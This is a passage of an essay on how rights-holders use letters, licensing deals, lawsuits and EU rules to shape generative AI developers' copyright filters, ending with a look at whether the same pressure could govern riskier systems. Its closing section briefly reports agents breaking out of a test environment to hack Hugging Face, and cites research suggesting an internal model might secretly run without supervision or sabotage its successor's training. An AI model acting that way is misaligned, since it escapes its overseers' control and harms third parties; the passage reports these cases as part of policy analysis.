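Barkin explains in *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* that OpenAI's original process for Sora 2 also required owners to fill in a form for each character or flag particular videos, and they could not ask OpenAI to exclude everything they owned. If each request took 15 minutes, the illustrator with 40 characters would need ten hours for Sora alone. If the other 14 developers copied the process, she would need almost four weeks of full-time work to cover all 15.

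She would also have had to learn that the form existed. OpenAI had briefed some studios and agencies, but independent artists had to find out about the policy on their own, and those who avoid generative AI might never have heard of it, as Cartoon Brew pointed out.

There is a reasonable case for asking owners to be specific. A developer can't block "everything I own" without knowing what that is, and the law on takedown notices also requires owners to identify the work. But OpenAI could have accepted a list of works in a single request. That would have given it the same information with much less effort from owners.

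OpenAI soon promised an opt-in rule instead, which should help small creators most because it protects owners who do nothing. In practice, though, a filter can block only the characters it recognises. OpenAI's staff could name SpongeBob without help from his owner, but they had no way of knowing about the heroine of a webcomic with 2,000 readers.

### A studio's character and an illustrator's style

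Many illustrators' most valuable asset is their style, which copyright generally doesn't protect. Suppose an artist is known for ink drawings of gloomy foxes in raincoats. If the same fox appears in story after story, she may be able to protect it as a character, as Disney does with Elsa. But if she draws a different fox each time, a user can ask an AI model for "a gloomy fox in a raincoat" in her style and get a picture that copies none of hers, without needing to commission one.

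Greg Rutkowski, a Polish artist who paints fantasy landscapes, was an early example of this. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion, compared with about 2,000 for Picasso. Users wanted the general look of his lighting and dragons, and he had no famous character that a developer could put on a blocklist.

The law leaves style unprotected for good reasons. Illustrators learn by borrowing from one another, and if anyone could own a style, Disney would own several and have far more money than Rutkowski to defend them. Protecting style would probably leave small artists worse off.

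Unusually, OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists favoured scattered individuals over studios. Public criticism can therefore sometimes help an unorganised group, at least when the company gives up little by agreeing. The artists have no contract that would stop OpenAI from dropping the rule.

### Do small creators benefit indirectly?

Large rights-holders often say their victories help everyone. An opinion piece in Music Business Worldwide, *The settlement between Universal and Udio is a win for musicians everywhere*, called the deal further evidence that "training must be paid for".

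The best evidence for this view comes from the courts. In May 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein let independent musicians pursue a claim that Udio had bypassed YouTube's and Spotify's access controls to copy songs. Sony had already paid to argue a similar claim, which he allowed. He saw "no reason to deviate" from that reasoning, according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026).

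This kind of claim is particularly useful to small creators because the statute sets damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and most courts don't require the owner to have registered the work. But the musicians have only gotten past an early stage of the case, and Hellerstein dismissed their claim that Udio's songs were unlawful adaptations of theirs, though he allowed them to try again. Independent artists suing Suno did somewhat better in another court, which found that they had plausibly alleged both copyright infringement and a DMCA violation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026).

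Settlements are weaker evidence than rulings because they bind only the parties that sign them. Universal's deal with Udio shows that a company with Universal's catalogue can get paid. An independent singer who refuses to license their songs has little bargaining power, because Udio could train a useful model without them.

Some restrictions do protect musicians in general. Streaming services divide a pool of revenue according to how often people play each song, so AI songs that attract listeners reduce everybody else's share. By keeping its songs off other services, Udio protects musicians who have no connection with Universal. The size of this benefit is hard to estimate. The streaming service Deezer reported in April 2026 that AI-generated songs made up about 44% of its daily uploads, as the American Federation of Musicians noted, but songs that nobody plays take nothing from the pool.

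For filters, there is little sign of an indirect benefit, since a block on Disney's characters does nothing for a webcomic.

Individual creators have also helped studios and publishers by taking the early risk of suing. Three illustrators sued Midjourney in January 2023, more than two years before Disney did, and three authors brought the *Bartz* case. Studios and publishers can now use what those cases revealed.

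### How creators pool their power

Those early suits were possible, despite the problem Olson described, because they were proposed class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. No illustrator or author had enough at stake to justify the cost, but the lawyers in a class action usually work for a share of the winnings. In the earlier example, a firm that expected 15% of the illustrators' $1 billion would have more at stake ($150 million) than the studio, so it would have a reason to pay for a suit that benefits the whole group.

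Class actions work best when the defendant did the same thing to everyone, such as downloading a library of pirated books. They are much less suited to claims about a model's outputs, because a court would have to compare each generated picture with a particular drawing. They also tend to end in payments rather than guardrails that somebody must maintain.

Olson thought large groups needed "selective incentives", which reward or penalise individual members depending on whether they contribute. Unions have many such incentives, including pensions and health plans, and they can add AI to the issues they already bargain over. SAG-AFTRA raised Bryan Cranston's complaint with OpenAI, and he later thanked the company for blocking deepfakes of him, according to Digital Watch's *New copyright settings announced for Sora 2 video generation*. The union has since demanded that Google and all other AI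 providers close gaps in their own protections, Gizmodo reported.

However, the known examples of performers getting quick results, including Cranston, all involve famous people. A background actor can use the same consent controls, but may never learn that a model has copied her face.

Unions have had less success where their members don't own the rights to their work. When Disney licensed its characters to OpenAI, the deal excluded performers' faces and voices but included characters that animators had drawn. According to Cartoon Brew, the Animation Guild said its members "have never received compensation for the licensing of these characters" and would get nothing from the videos users made with them. Under US law, an employer normally owns what its employees create on the job. Disney could fairly answer that it paid the animators wages whether or not the films succeeded. Even so, a rights-holder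 and the person who made the work may have different interests.

Talent agencies already know who their clients are and earn a commission from them, so they can take on one more task with little extra effort. CineD reported that United Talent Agency, like WME, opted out its entire roster after Sora 2 appeared. It isn't clear how OpenAI handled these blanket notices before it changed the policy. Creators without an agent had to fill in the forms themselves.

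A collecting society licenses the works of many members together and divides the fees among them. This suits AI licensing, since a developer can't negotiate separately with a million songwriters. In September 2025 the Swedish society STIM began offering a collective licence for AI training. Two months later the German society GEMA won a case against OpenAI that no single songwriter would have found worth bringing. A Munich court ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in the lyrics of nine songs, which its models had memorised and could reproduce.

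Such societies are harder to set up in the United States, where competitors who agree on a common price risk breaking antitrust law. The two largest US societies for songwriters, ASCAP and BMI, have operated under court-supervised agreements with the government since 1941. A society may also pay out according to popularity, in which case most members would receive very little.

### Do the artists get paid?

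The day after Universal announced its deal with Udio, the Music Artists Coalition asked how the companies would divide the revenue and obtain artists' consent, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*. The coalition wants artists to control whether AI companies train on their music, to share in the revenue and to see the terms of the deals, Complete Music Update (2025) reported.

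In his September note, Kyncl wrote that Warner's artists and songwriters would share the revenue from Suno's more than 2 million paying subscribers. He didn't give a percentage in the parts that Axios published, and without one an artist can't tell whether the share is generous or trivial.

Session musicians, who play on recordings without being the named artist, say they have received nothing. Their union, the American Federation of Musicians, sued Universal and Warner in June 2026 over the Suno and Udio deals. The union cites a clause in its labour agreement that requires a label to pay the musicians when it puts a recording to a new use, and to tell the union which recordings are involved. It says the labels have done neither.

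In August, the labels asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that the agreement sets no pay scale for AI and that the two sides should settle the matter in their contract talks, according to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026). The agreement does set a percentage of licensing revenue for some new uses, such as video games. For other new uses, it requires the label to pay whatever the musicians would have earned if they had made the recording for that purpose. The labels have a point that nobody hires musicians to make training data, so there is no obvious rate. That makes the payment hard to calculate, but it doesn't explain why the labels won't identify the recordings.

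In *US musicians union sues UMG and Warner Music*, Universal tells Music Business Worldwide that it makes AI licensing agreements to ensure that artists are paid. Houghton writes that labels "keep 100% of the proceeds", which Kyncl's note contradicts. The claims are partly compatible if named artists share the revenue under their royalty contracts while session players, who usually earn a fee per session, do not. The union argued in September that the labels had sued Suno and Udio in the name of human creators and then claimed that those creators were owed nothing. Judge Edgardo Ramos was still considering the labels' request in mid-September.

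### What users gain and lose

Filters block some lawful requests, and users sometimes lose features they have paid for, as Udio's customers did when the company stopped downloads. Users may also get fewer rights in what they make. According to the American Federation of Musicians, users of Udio's licensed service will choose a particular artist and recording to work from, and the participating rights-holders will own the result.

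Licences can also give users things they couldn't safely have before. Disney's agreement with TikTok lets users make short videos that draw on Disney's films and television shows, according to CBS News' *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars*. A fan who wants a cheerful clip of Spider-Man is better off with this deal than with an outright block, but a satirist probably isn't, because Disney won't allow every kind of joke.

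Users are an almost perfect example of a latent group. When a model refuses to make a birthday card, one person loses a few minutes, and nobody joins an organisation over that. Developers represent users' interests only to the extent that refusals drive customers away. Campaign groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights organisation, also argue for users in court, but they have no part in private deals.

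### Large developers and small ones

Large developers pay for licences and give up some popular outputs. In return they get better data, less legal risk and possibly less competition. Suno's experience suggests that a settlement needn't ruin a company. About six months after settling with Warner, Suno raised $400 million at a $5.4 billion valuation, according to Music Business Worldwide.

The effect on competition comes from fixed costs. Suppose licences and the filters they require cost $50 million a year. A developer with 500 million users would pay 10 cents per user, while one with 500,000 would pay $100. The Electronic Frontier Foundation similarly warned in *AI and Copyright* (2025) that if training required licences, the companies able to afford them could lock in their dominance, and individual artists would see little of the money.

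That warning is plausible for general-purpose models, which need enormous amounts of material, but less so for specialised ones. The academic publisher Wiley has licensed its works to Perplexity and to lesser-known companies such as OpenEvidence and Potato, according to Publishers Weekly. Warner's partners include the startups Klay and Udio. Owners can also charge a share of revenue instead of a flat fee. That would suit a small developer much better, although the developer would still have to pay for filters.

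The problem is harder for developers of open models, who publish the weights for anyone to download. They can't make users keep a filter on, and they can't count outputs to calculate royalties. They could leave a studio's films out of the training data, but a user could add them back with further training. A studio therefore has good reason to refuse these developers a licence. If courts required a licence, only closed models could legally offer the studio's characters.

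The Authors Guild and three publishers' associations say licensing also benefits developers. In a brief supporting the music publishers against Anthropic, they wrote that a healthy market gives AI companies "high-quality materials to train better, more sophisticated AI models" while protecting owners from uncompensated use, Publishers Weekly reported. They argued that without payment there would be no sustainable way to fund journalism and books. In October, the Copyright Alliance (2026), whose members range from individual photographers to large media companies, more bluntly asked the court hearing the OpenAI cases to stop generative AI's "stealing" of creative works.

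The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a licensing market could fund writers and still favour Google over a startup. If using the books requires permission, a startup that can't pay has no better excuse than a new restaurant that can't pay for its food. If the use is fair, the licence fee is an unnecessary barrier, and large companies can most easily afford it.

### Licensing one developer and blocking its rival

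If Disney's deal with OpenAI had gone ahead, Sora would have offered Elsa for a year while Google had to block her. In *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal* (2025), the Writers Guild of America East welcomed Disney's letter to Google but complained that the licence seemed to "sanction" OpenAI's theft of guild members' work.

Owners can answer that exclusive licensing is an ordinary use of property. When a novelist sells a book to one publisher, or a studio sells a film to one streaming service, nobody thinks the other publishers or services have been cheated. Exclusivity can also persuade a licensee to invest, because competitors can't benefit from its marketing. US antitrust guidelines generally treat exclusive licences as a concern only when the parties would otherwise compete with one another.

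The planned investment complicates this a little, since Disney would have owned part of OpenAI, which gained from Google's restrictions. But $1 billion was only about 0.2% of OpenAI's valuation in late 2025. Disney had much more to gain from controlling its characters than from weakening Google.

An exclusive right to Elsa does limited harm to competition as long as Google can still draw other ice queens. The harm grows if Google's filter also blocks lookalikes that Disney doesn't own, because only OpenAI, of the two companies, would then offer them. Exclusive training licences could do more damage than exclusive characters. An image generator can manage without one character, but a music generator that can't license any major label's catalogue may not be able to compete.

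## How does it compare with public regulation?

A studio that finds its characters in a model's output can write to the developer, as Disney did to Google, or sue. Since August 2026 it has also been able to complain to a public regulator in the European Union. The regulator must apply a published rule, and the developer can challenge the outcome in court. No US agency has a similar role for copyright, so American rights-holders rely on letters, deals and lawsuits.

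### The EU's copyright duties

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, two duties on copyright. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

The policy must specifically address opt-outs. EU law lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis of large amounts of material) unless the owner has reserved that right. The EU therefore starts from an opt-out rule for training, much like the one studios rejected when OpenAI applied it to characters in Sora.

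Article 53 of the EU's AI Act doesn't specify what a model must refuse. The detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the act, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Two measures in the code's copyright chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, come closest to what rights-holders demand in their letters. Measure 1.4 commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content "in an infringing manner". This commitment applies whether the developer uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another company. Signatories' terms of service must also ban infringing uses, though developers of open models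 need only warn users about them.

Measure 1.5 requires signatories to provide a contact point and a way for rights-holders to complain electronically. Signatories must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless the complaints are plainly unfounded or repeat an earlier one. This process resembles the notice procedure that the music publishers negotiated with Anthropic, but it is open to any affected rights-holder, including an illustrator who cannot afford to sue.

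COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, points out that the experts dropped a stricter measure, aimed at memorisation in the model itself, from the final code. A developer can therefore keep a model that has memorised a song, as long as a filter or a refusal stops the song from reaching users in an infringing way.

The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show that it meets the copyright duties in some other way. Meta, ByteDance, MiniMax, Midjourney, Suno and Udio are not on the list. Article 53 still applies to any of them that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, but the companies that have fought hardest with rights-holders have not promised to follow Measure 1.4.

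### What the Commission can enforce

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate models and get access to them (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). It can also require a developer to withdraw a model.

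*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the Commission picked developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions. A company that doesn't answer gets a second request, and can be fined if it ignores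 that one too.

So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November, but these were about safety incidents. Several campaign groups and researchers have urged EU leaders to back the full range of penalties, including fines and removal from the market.

Staffing is one likely constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. The AI Office also has to cover subjects other than copyright, while a studio's lawyers can spend months on one developer.

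### Safety laws in California and New York

The main US state laws on advanced models don't cover copyright, but they show how legislators have approached much larger harms.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation.

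From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require similar companies to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill legislators originally passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this rule.

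Neither law lists requests that a model must refuse. A developer could comply with SB 53 and still let its own staff decide which questions about viruses are too dangerous to answer.

The laws can still affect refusals indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that promises to block help with biological weapons can be penalized if it doesn't. Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers is stricter about changes. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, while the agreement bars Anthropic from materially weakening its lyrics guardrails.

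Anthropic could owe up to about $3 billion in the publishers' second suit, 3,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The gap doesn't measure lawmakers' priorities, because copyright damages grow with the number of works infringed and victims of a catastrophe could sue under other laws. But a company that weighs only legal costs has more reason to fix a filter that lets lyrics through than to file an incident report on time.

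Legislators can ban particular outputs. From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act reportedly prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people who haven't consented. These outputs have few lawful uses, so a ban needs little judgment about context, far less than a ban on pictures of Disney's Elsa would.

### When a court orders the filter

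Lawsuits fall between private demands and public regulation because a rights-holder chooses whether to sue and what to ask for, but a judge decides what the law requires and has to give reasons.

In one of the earliest examples, China's Guangzhou Internet Court ruled in February 2024 against a service that drew Ultraman, a giant superhero from Japanese television, when users typed his name. The court held that the service had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the character. It ordered the company to adopt technical measures against infringing images and to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), according to Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*.

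The company had already blocked the word "Ultraman", but the court found that users could still generate him by typing "Tiga", the name of one version of the character. It told the company to extend its keyword filter until ordinary prompts about Ultraman no longer produced substantially similar pictures. The owner also wanted Ultraman removed from the training data, but the court refused because the company was using another firm's model and had not trained it.

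The court also found that the company had been careless because it gave owners no way to complain, didn't warn users about infringement and didn't label its pictures as AI-generated. The court took these duties from rules on generative AI that Chinese regulators had introduced the year before, so public regulation helped decide a private lawsuit.

Two later Chinese cases concerned platforms where users train add-ons, small files that teach an existing image model to draw a particular character. A Hangzhou court held a platform liable for contributing to infringement because it should have known about users' Ultraman add-ons and failed to act. The court ordered the platform to delete them and pay 30,000 yuan, and an appeal court ruled on the case in December 2024. In November 2025, a Shanghai court held a user liable for making an add-on of Medusa, a character from an animated series, but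 cleared the platform because it had taken reasonable care.

The facts differ from those in the Guangzhou case, where the company's own service made the pictures, so the three cases don't show that Chinese courts have become more lenient. They do give other platforms some idea of what reasonable care involves, which other developers can't get from Google's private exchanges with Disney.

### The Munich lyrics ruling

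The German society GEMA won its lyrics case against OpenAI in November 2025, partly because of how the Munich court understood memorisation. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns and don't store particular texts, and that users are responsible for what they ask ChatGPT to write.

The court rejected both arguments. Because simple prompts could reliably retrieve the lyrics, it held that the model contained them and that this counted as a copy under German law, even though the text existed only as numerical weights. In the court's view, the exception for text and data mining covers copies a developer makes to analyse works, but not a lasting copy inside the finished model. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because OpenAI had chosen the training data and run the model. In California, Anthropic is asking Judge Lee to reach the opposite conclusion on that question.

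S&P Global's *Generative AI Digest* (2025) notes that the court ordered OpenAI to pay damages. OpenAI said it disagreed with the decision, which was open to appeal.

If higher courts accept the reasoning, a developer could satisfy Measure 1.4 by filtering the lyrics from its model's outputs and still infringe copyright by keeping a model that has memorised them. The code's copyright chapter allows for this kind of gap by saying that following it does not amount to complying with copyright law.

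In the same month, a British court took a different view of a model's weights. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't show that the training took place in the UK. The High Court then held that the weights were not an "infringing copy" because they do not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, S&P Global reports. The two cases involved different statutes and different evidence, since GEMA could show a model reciting its members' songs. But a developer that serves both countries now faces a German ruling that treats memorisation as copying and a British one that treats a model as containing no copies.

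### Who gets to see the evidence?

A lawsuit gives rights-holders a right to inspect a company's internal materials, which Section 512 notices and cease-and-desist letters do not. The September 2026 order requiring Midjourney to copy its training data for the studios' lawyers grants unusually thorough access.

According to PayAuthors, the order covers Midjourney's video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and the copy must include captions and other descriptive data. Midjourney must identify everywhere it stores this material. A named person must swear under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, and the studios can question that person under oath.

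The studios are also getting records of what Midjourney's customers made. ACEDS's *Disney v Midjourney* explains that Midjourney stores each prompt and the resulting files as a "job". These records could therefore show how often subscribers generated Darth Vader. The full set would be enormous, and a studio would have little reason to trust a sample that Midjourney had picked.

The solution was a sample that either side can check. Twigger, who discusses the procedure on a podcast about electronic evidence, says it uses SHA-256, a public formula that turns any piece of text into a long number. A simplified version would work like this:

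1. The two sides define which jobs are eligible, for instance those that mention particular characters.
2. Midjourney runs each eligible job's ID through the formula. The result looks random, but the same ID always gives the same number.
3. It sorts the jobs by that number and takes the first 10,000.
4. It gives the studios the full list of IDs and numbers, so that they can repeat the draw and confirm how many jobs were eligible.

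If 3% of those 10,000 jobs contained a protected character, the true share among eligible jobs would very probably be between 2.7% and 3.3%. The records also include moderation flags, which could help show how well Midjourney's filters work. Outside researchers have never had data this good on an image generator's copyright guardrails, and they may not see these records either, because courts usually let companies keep such material confidential.

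Midjourney gets less information in return. It wanted to know which prompts the studios had tried, including those that failed to produce their characters. According to Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, the court made the studios disclose only the prompts behind the images in their complaints. The studios' lawyers chose those images to support their claims, so without the failed attempts nobody can tell how difficult it was to produce them. The studios must also hand over documents about image and video generators that they are using the disputed works to develop for consumers, but not documents about internal tools.

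The Commission's legal powers are comparable to those of rights-holders in some ways and wider in others. It can demand any information it needs to check compliance, and it can test a model directly without suing anyone. But in its first copyright requests, it asked companies to explain themselves, which is much less than copying five generations of training data. California's law gives the state even less, mainly incident reports and summaries of risk assessments.

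Public regulation makes evidence more widely available. Only the studios' lawyers and experts can search Midjourney's data, while anyone can read a training summary under Article 53. The official template asks developers to list the websites they took the most material from. An illustrator could learn that a developer had scraped the site where she posts her drawings, though not which drawings it took. This access depends on enforcement, since many developers had published only sketchy summaries or none, according to Euractiv.

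### How public law and private deals interact

Rights-holders' private power comes from public law, so a studio's legal threats are weaker in a country whose courts interpret its rights narrowly. After the Getty ruling, a British rights-holder who objects only to the contents of a model's weights has a weaker case than a German one.

Private deals fill gaps that legislators leave. The EU code, for example, calls for "appropriate" safeguards but doesn't specify what share of infringing outputs they must stop. The Motion Picture Association could tell ByteDance privately what its members would accept.

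Both sides lobby over new laws because these could change their bargaining positions. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the US government to protect AI training as fair use. Copyright owners have backed bills that would strengthen their position, such as the TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in 2025. It would let copyright owners who suspect that a model was trained on their work subpoena the developer's records without first suing. The illustrator could then obtain a small part of what Disney is getting from Midjourney.

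Congress took up several copyright bills in September 2026, before its recess for the midterm elections. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from September 2026*, Kim (2026), who writes for the Copyright Alliance, a group that lobbies for copyright owners, describes a "great flurry" of activity, including movement on bills in both the House and the Senate. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session begins in January 2027 will lapse.

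### Australia's proposed safe harbour

Australia has had the most direct fight of this kind. In October 2025, its government ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining. In July 2026, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said nobody should train AI on Australian work unless the artist controls its use and price, and that "anything less, is theft". Two months later, a leak revealed that ministers were considering ways to let developers train on local content, according to Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026).

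One reported option would give developers a safe harbour if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of licences. In October the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights-holders' groups told Albanese in a letter that this would reverse the default by letting developers take work without permission. They also complained that only the "lucky few" with whom developers chose to negotiate would be paid.

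That criticism is strongest against the option that requires a set number of deals. A developer would sign with the largest catalogues first and might reach its quota before it got to independent artists, who would then have neither a deal nor the right to sue. A fund could in principle pay everyone, but the owners fear that it would pay too little. For developers, either option would remove most of the legal threat in the compliance inequality, at least for training.

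By 2 November the government had still not released any draft law. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), another group of owners, understood that the government was considering a licence set by statute, quotas for deals, and extended collective licensing, which lets a society license works even by creators who never joined it. The coalition argued that all of these would end the voluntary market. Owners cite that market in court as evidence that unlicensed training harms them, so they have a lot to lose if a government replaces it.

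Owners also took their case to the public. *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* (Laguilles, 2026) reports a poll of 1,524 adults, published by the Australian Recording Industry Association, in which 78% wanted to keep the rule that AI companies need permission and 9% wanted to remove it. An interested party paid for the poll, and people tend to favour asking permission when a question is worded that way, but wording alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

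A former head of Australia's competition regulator has joined critics of the government's proposed AI copyright reforms. He wants the government to rely on licensing talks or the courts instead, and warns that the reforms could face a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). The most likely ground for a challenge is the constitution's requirement that the federal government acquire property on "just terms".

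In Australia, rights-holders had to make their arguments in public letters, and parliament will have to vote on any new law, whereas a brand appendix requires neither.

### Seven criteria

Private demands usually work faster than public regulation. OpenAI promised to change Sora's policy within three days of launch, whereas the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act on models began more than five years after it first proposed the law. That comparison is a little unfair, because legislators also took years to write the copyright laws that rights-holders' letters rely on. Once a law exists, public bodies can act quickly. The Guangzhou court decided the Ultraman case less than six weeks after accepting it, which is less time than Google took to block Elsa.

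Public rules cover more companies and more rights-holders than private demands do. A private demand works only if the company agrees or a court orders it to comply. Midjourney declined when the studios asked it for filters, as the Center for Art Law's *Framing the Future* (2025) recounts. A regulator doesn't need the company's agreement, and the duties the EU places on AI companies protect even rights-holders who have never heard of the model.

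The Guangzhou order was more precise than most private rules. It covered only pictures substantially similar to Ultraman, which is roughly what copyright protects, whereas Disney's contract with OpenAI would have barred showing Mickey Mouse with alcohol. Measure 1.4 of the code also follows the law, since it targets only infringing reproduction. But neither the court nor the code penalizes a company for blocking too much, so a developer could satisfy both with a very crude filter.

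The EU's rule on outputs, Measure 1.4, is public. This also makes it much easier to inspect than private equivalents such as ByteDance's memorandum with the Motion Picture Association, which nobody outside the talks can read. But the code only encourages signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policies, so users may know the rule without knowing how a company applies it.

Developers and rights-holders can appeal against a court's decision, as the Hangzhou case shows. Users have no real equivalent under either system. Gemini's users can't appeal when it refuses a lawful parody, and Measure 1.5 gives a complaints procedure only to rights-holders. Anyone can report a suspected breach of the AI Act to the Commission, but refusing a lawful request doesn't breach the act.

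The EU has shown it could write such a right. Its 2019 copyright directive makes large video and social platforms responsible for infringing uploads, but also says that their efforts to prevent infringement must not block lawful uploads, including parodies and quotations. Users can complain about a wrongful block and have a person review it. In 2022 the EU's highest court upheld the system partly because of these safeguards. The safeguards do not cover a model's refusals, however.

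Accountability is the clearest advantage of public regulation. The Commission answers to the European Parliament and the courts and has to hear from people outside the industry, whereas Disney's managers answer to shareholders, who have no particular interest in parody. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another, from a digital-rights group, to represent non-commercial ones. Although the forum can only advise, and well-funded companies lobby public bodies too, no one represented users when Disney and Google settled what Gemini would draw.

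| Criterion | Private demands and deals | Courts | Public regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 days for OpenAI's promise on Sora, about 2 months for Gemini | Under 6 weeks for Ultraman, over 3 years so far for the first music publishers' suit | Over 5 years from the AI Act's proposal to enforcement, then 3 weeks to the first requests |
| Coverage | Companies that give way, and owners who can threaten them | Only the parties, though others may follow the reasoning | Every developer and owner within the law's scope |
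| Precision | Can go beyond the law, as in Disney's ban on alcohol | Ultraman order limited to substantially similar images | Measure 1.4 limited to infringing outputs, with no penalty for overblocking |
| Transparency | ByteDance memorandum unpublished | Judgments give public reasons | Rules published, companies' detailed policies often not |
| Access to evidence | None by right | Midjourney must copy its training data for the studios' lawyers | Commission can demand information and test models, but has started with written questions |
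| Appeal | None for Gemini's users | For the parties, as in Hangzhou | Developers can go to court, but users have no remedy for a wrongful refusal |
| Accountability | To shareholders or members | To higher courts and the law | To elected bodies and courts, with advice from groups such as the Advisory Forum |

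## Could the same pressure govern more capable systems?

Disney got Google to change Gemini by sending it a letter and a handful of images. Someone worried that an AI model could help a terrorist make a virus can also write to Google, but has much less to threaten it with.

### Why the letters worked

The copyright cases suggest six conditions under which private pressure works, but the cases are few and the conditions are not an established legal test. Scholars who want to use lawsuits for AI safety mostly start from accident law rather than copyright.

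1. Somebody knows they are the victim. Disney didn't need an investigation to find out who owned Elsa.
2. The victim can see the output. Anyone could ask Nano Banana for a picture and save it.
3. The victim has enough at stake to act, as a studio does and most illustrators don't.
4. The victim can claim damages before the harm becomes severe. A copyright owner can seek statutory damages over a single picture.
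5. The defendant can pay. Once an award is big enough to bankrupt a company, a bigger one adds no further threat.
6. The company has a cheap way to comply, such as blocking a character's name.

Meeting the conditions makes compliance likely but doesn't guarantee it. All six arguably held for Midjourney, which ignored the studios' request for filters anyway.

### Three harms

If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the conversation is private, and nobody knows who the victims are until people fall ill. A researcher who gets a dangerous answer out of a model can warn the developer, but has lost nothing and so has no damages to claim. The total stake is enormous, but it is spread across the whole population, so the potential victims are a latent group in Olson's sense. After an attack, the damages could be too large for anyone to pay. The technical fix is the easiest part. Developers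 can use refusals and filters for questions about pathogens much as they do for lyrics, though these will also block some legitimate biologists.

The second harm involves AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by running programs or using websites. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The victim in such a case is a company with its own records and lawyers, and OpenAI can afford to pay for the damage. Keeping test agents off the internet is a fairly cheap fix, but it doesn't work for agents whose job is to use the internet.

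The third harm is that a company could lose control of a model it uses only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) suggests that such a model might secretly arrange to run without supervision or sabotage the training of its successor. People outside the company would not see this until the effects reached them.

It also isn't clear what the sender of a letter could ask the company to do. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies can slow some training to improve safety, as Cotra notes OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported doing, but this costs far more than a blocklist.

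| Condition | Copied character | Help with biological weapons | Agent's break-in | Loss of control inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victim | The owner | Nobody until an attack | The hacked company | Nobody until the harm spreads |
| Visible output | Yes | No, the chats are private | Partly, through traces on the victim's systems | No |
| Large enough stake | Yes for studios | Huge in total, but spread over everyone | Usually | Huge in total, but spread over everyone |
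| Damages before disaster | Yes | No | Yes, if an early break-in does limited damage | No |
| Solvent defendant | Usually | Not after mass deaths | Usually | Not in the worst cases |
| Cheap fix | Yes, if crude | Partly | Yes for test agents, less so for agents that work online | None known |

The break-in most resembles the copyright cases. In the other two, private claimants could make few legal threats unless the law changed.

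### Weil's proposal

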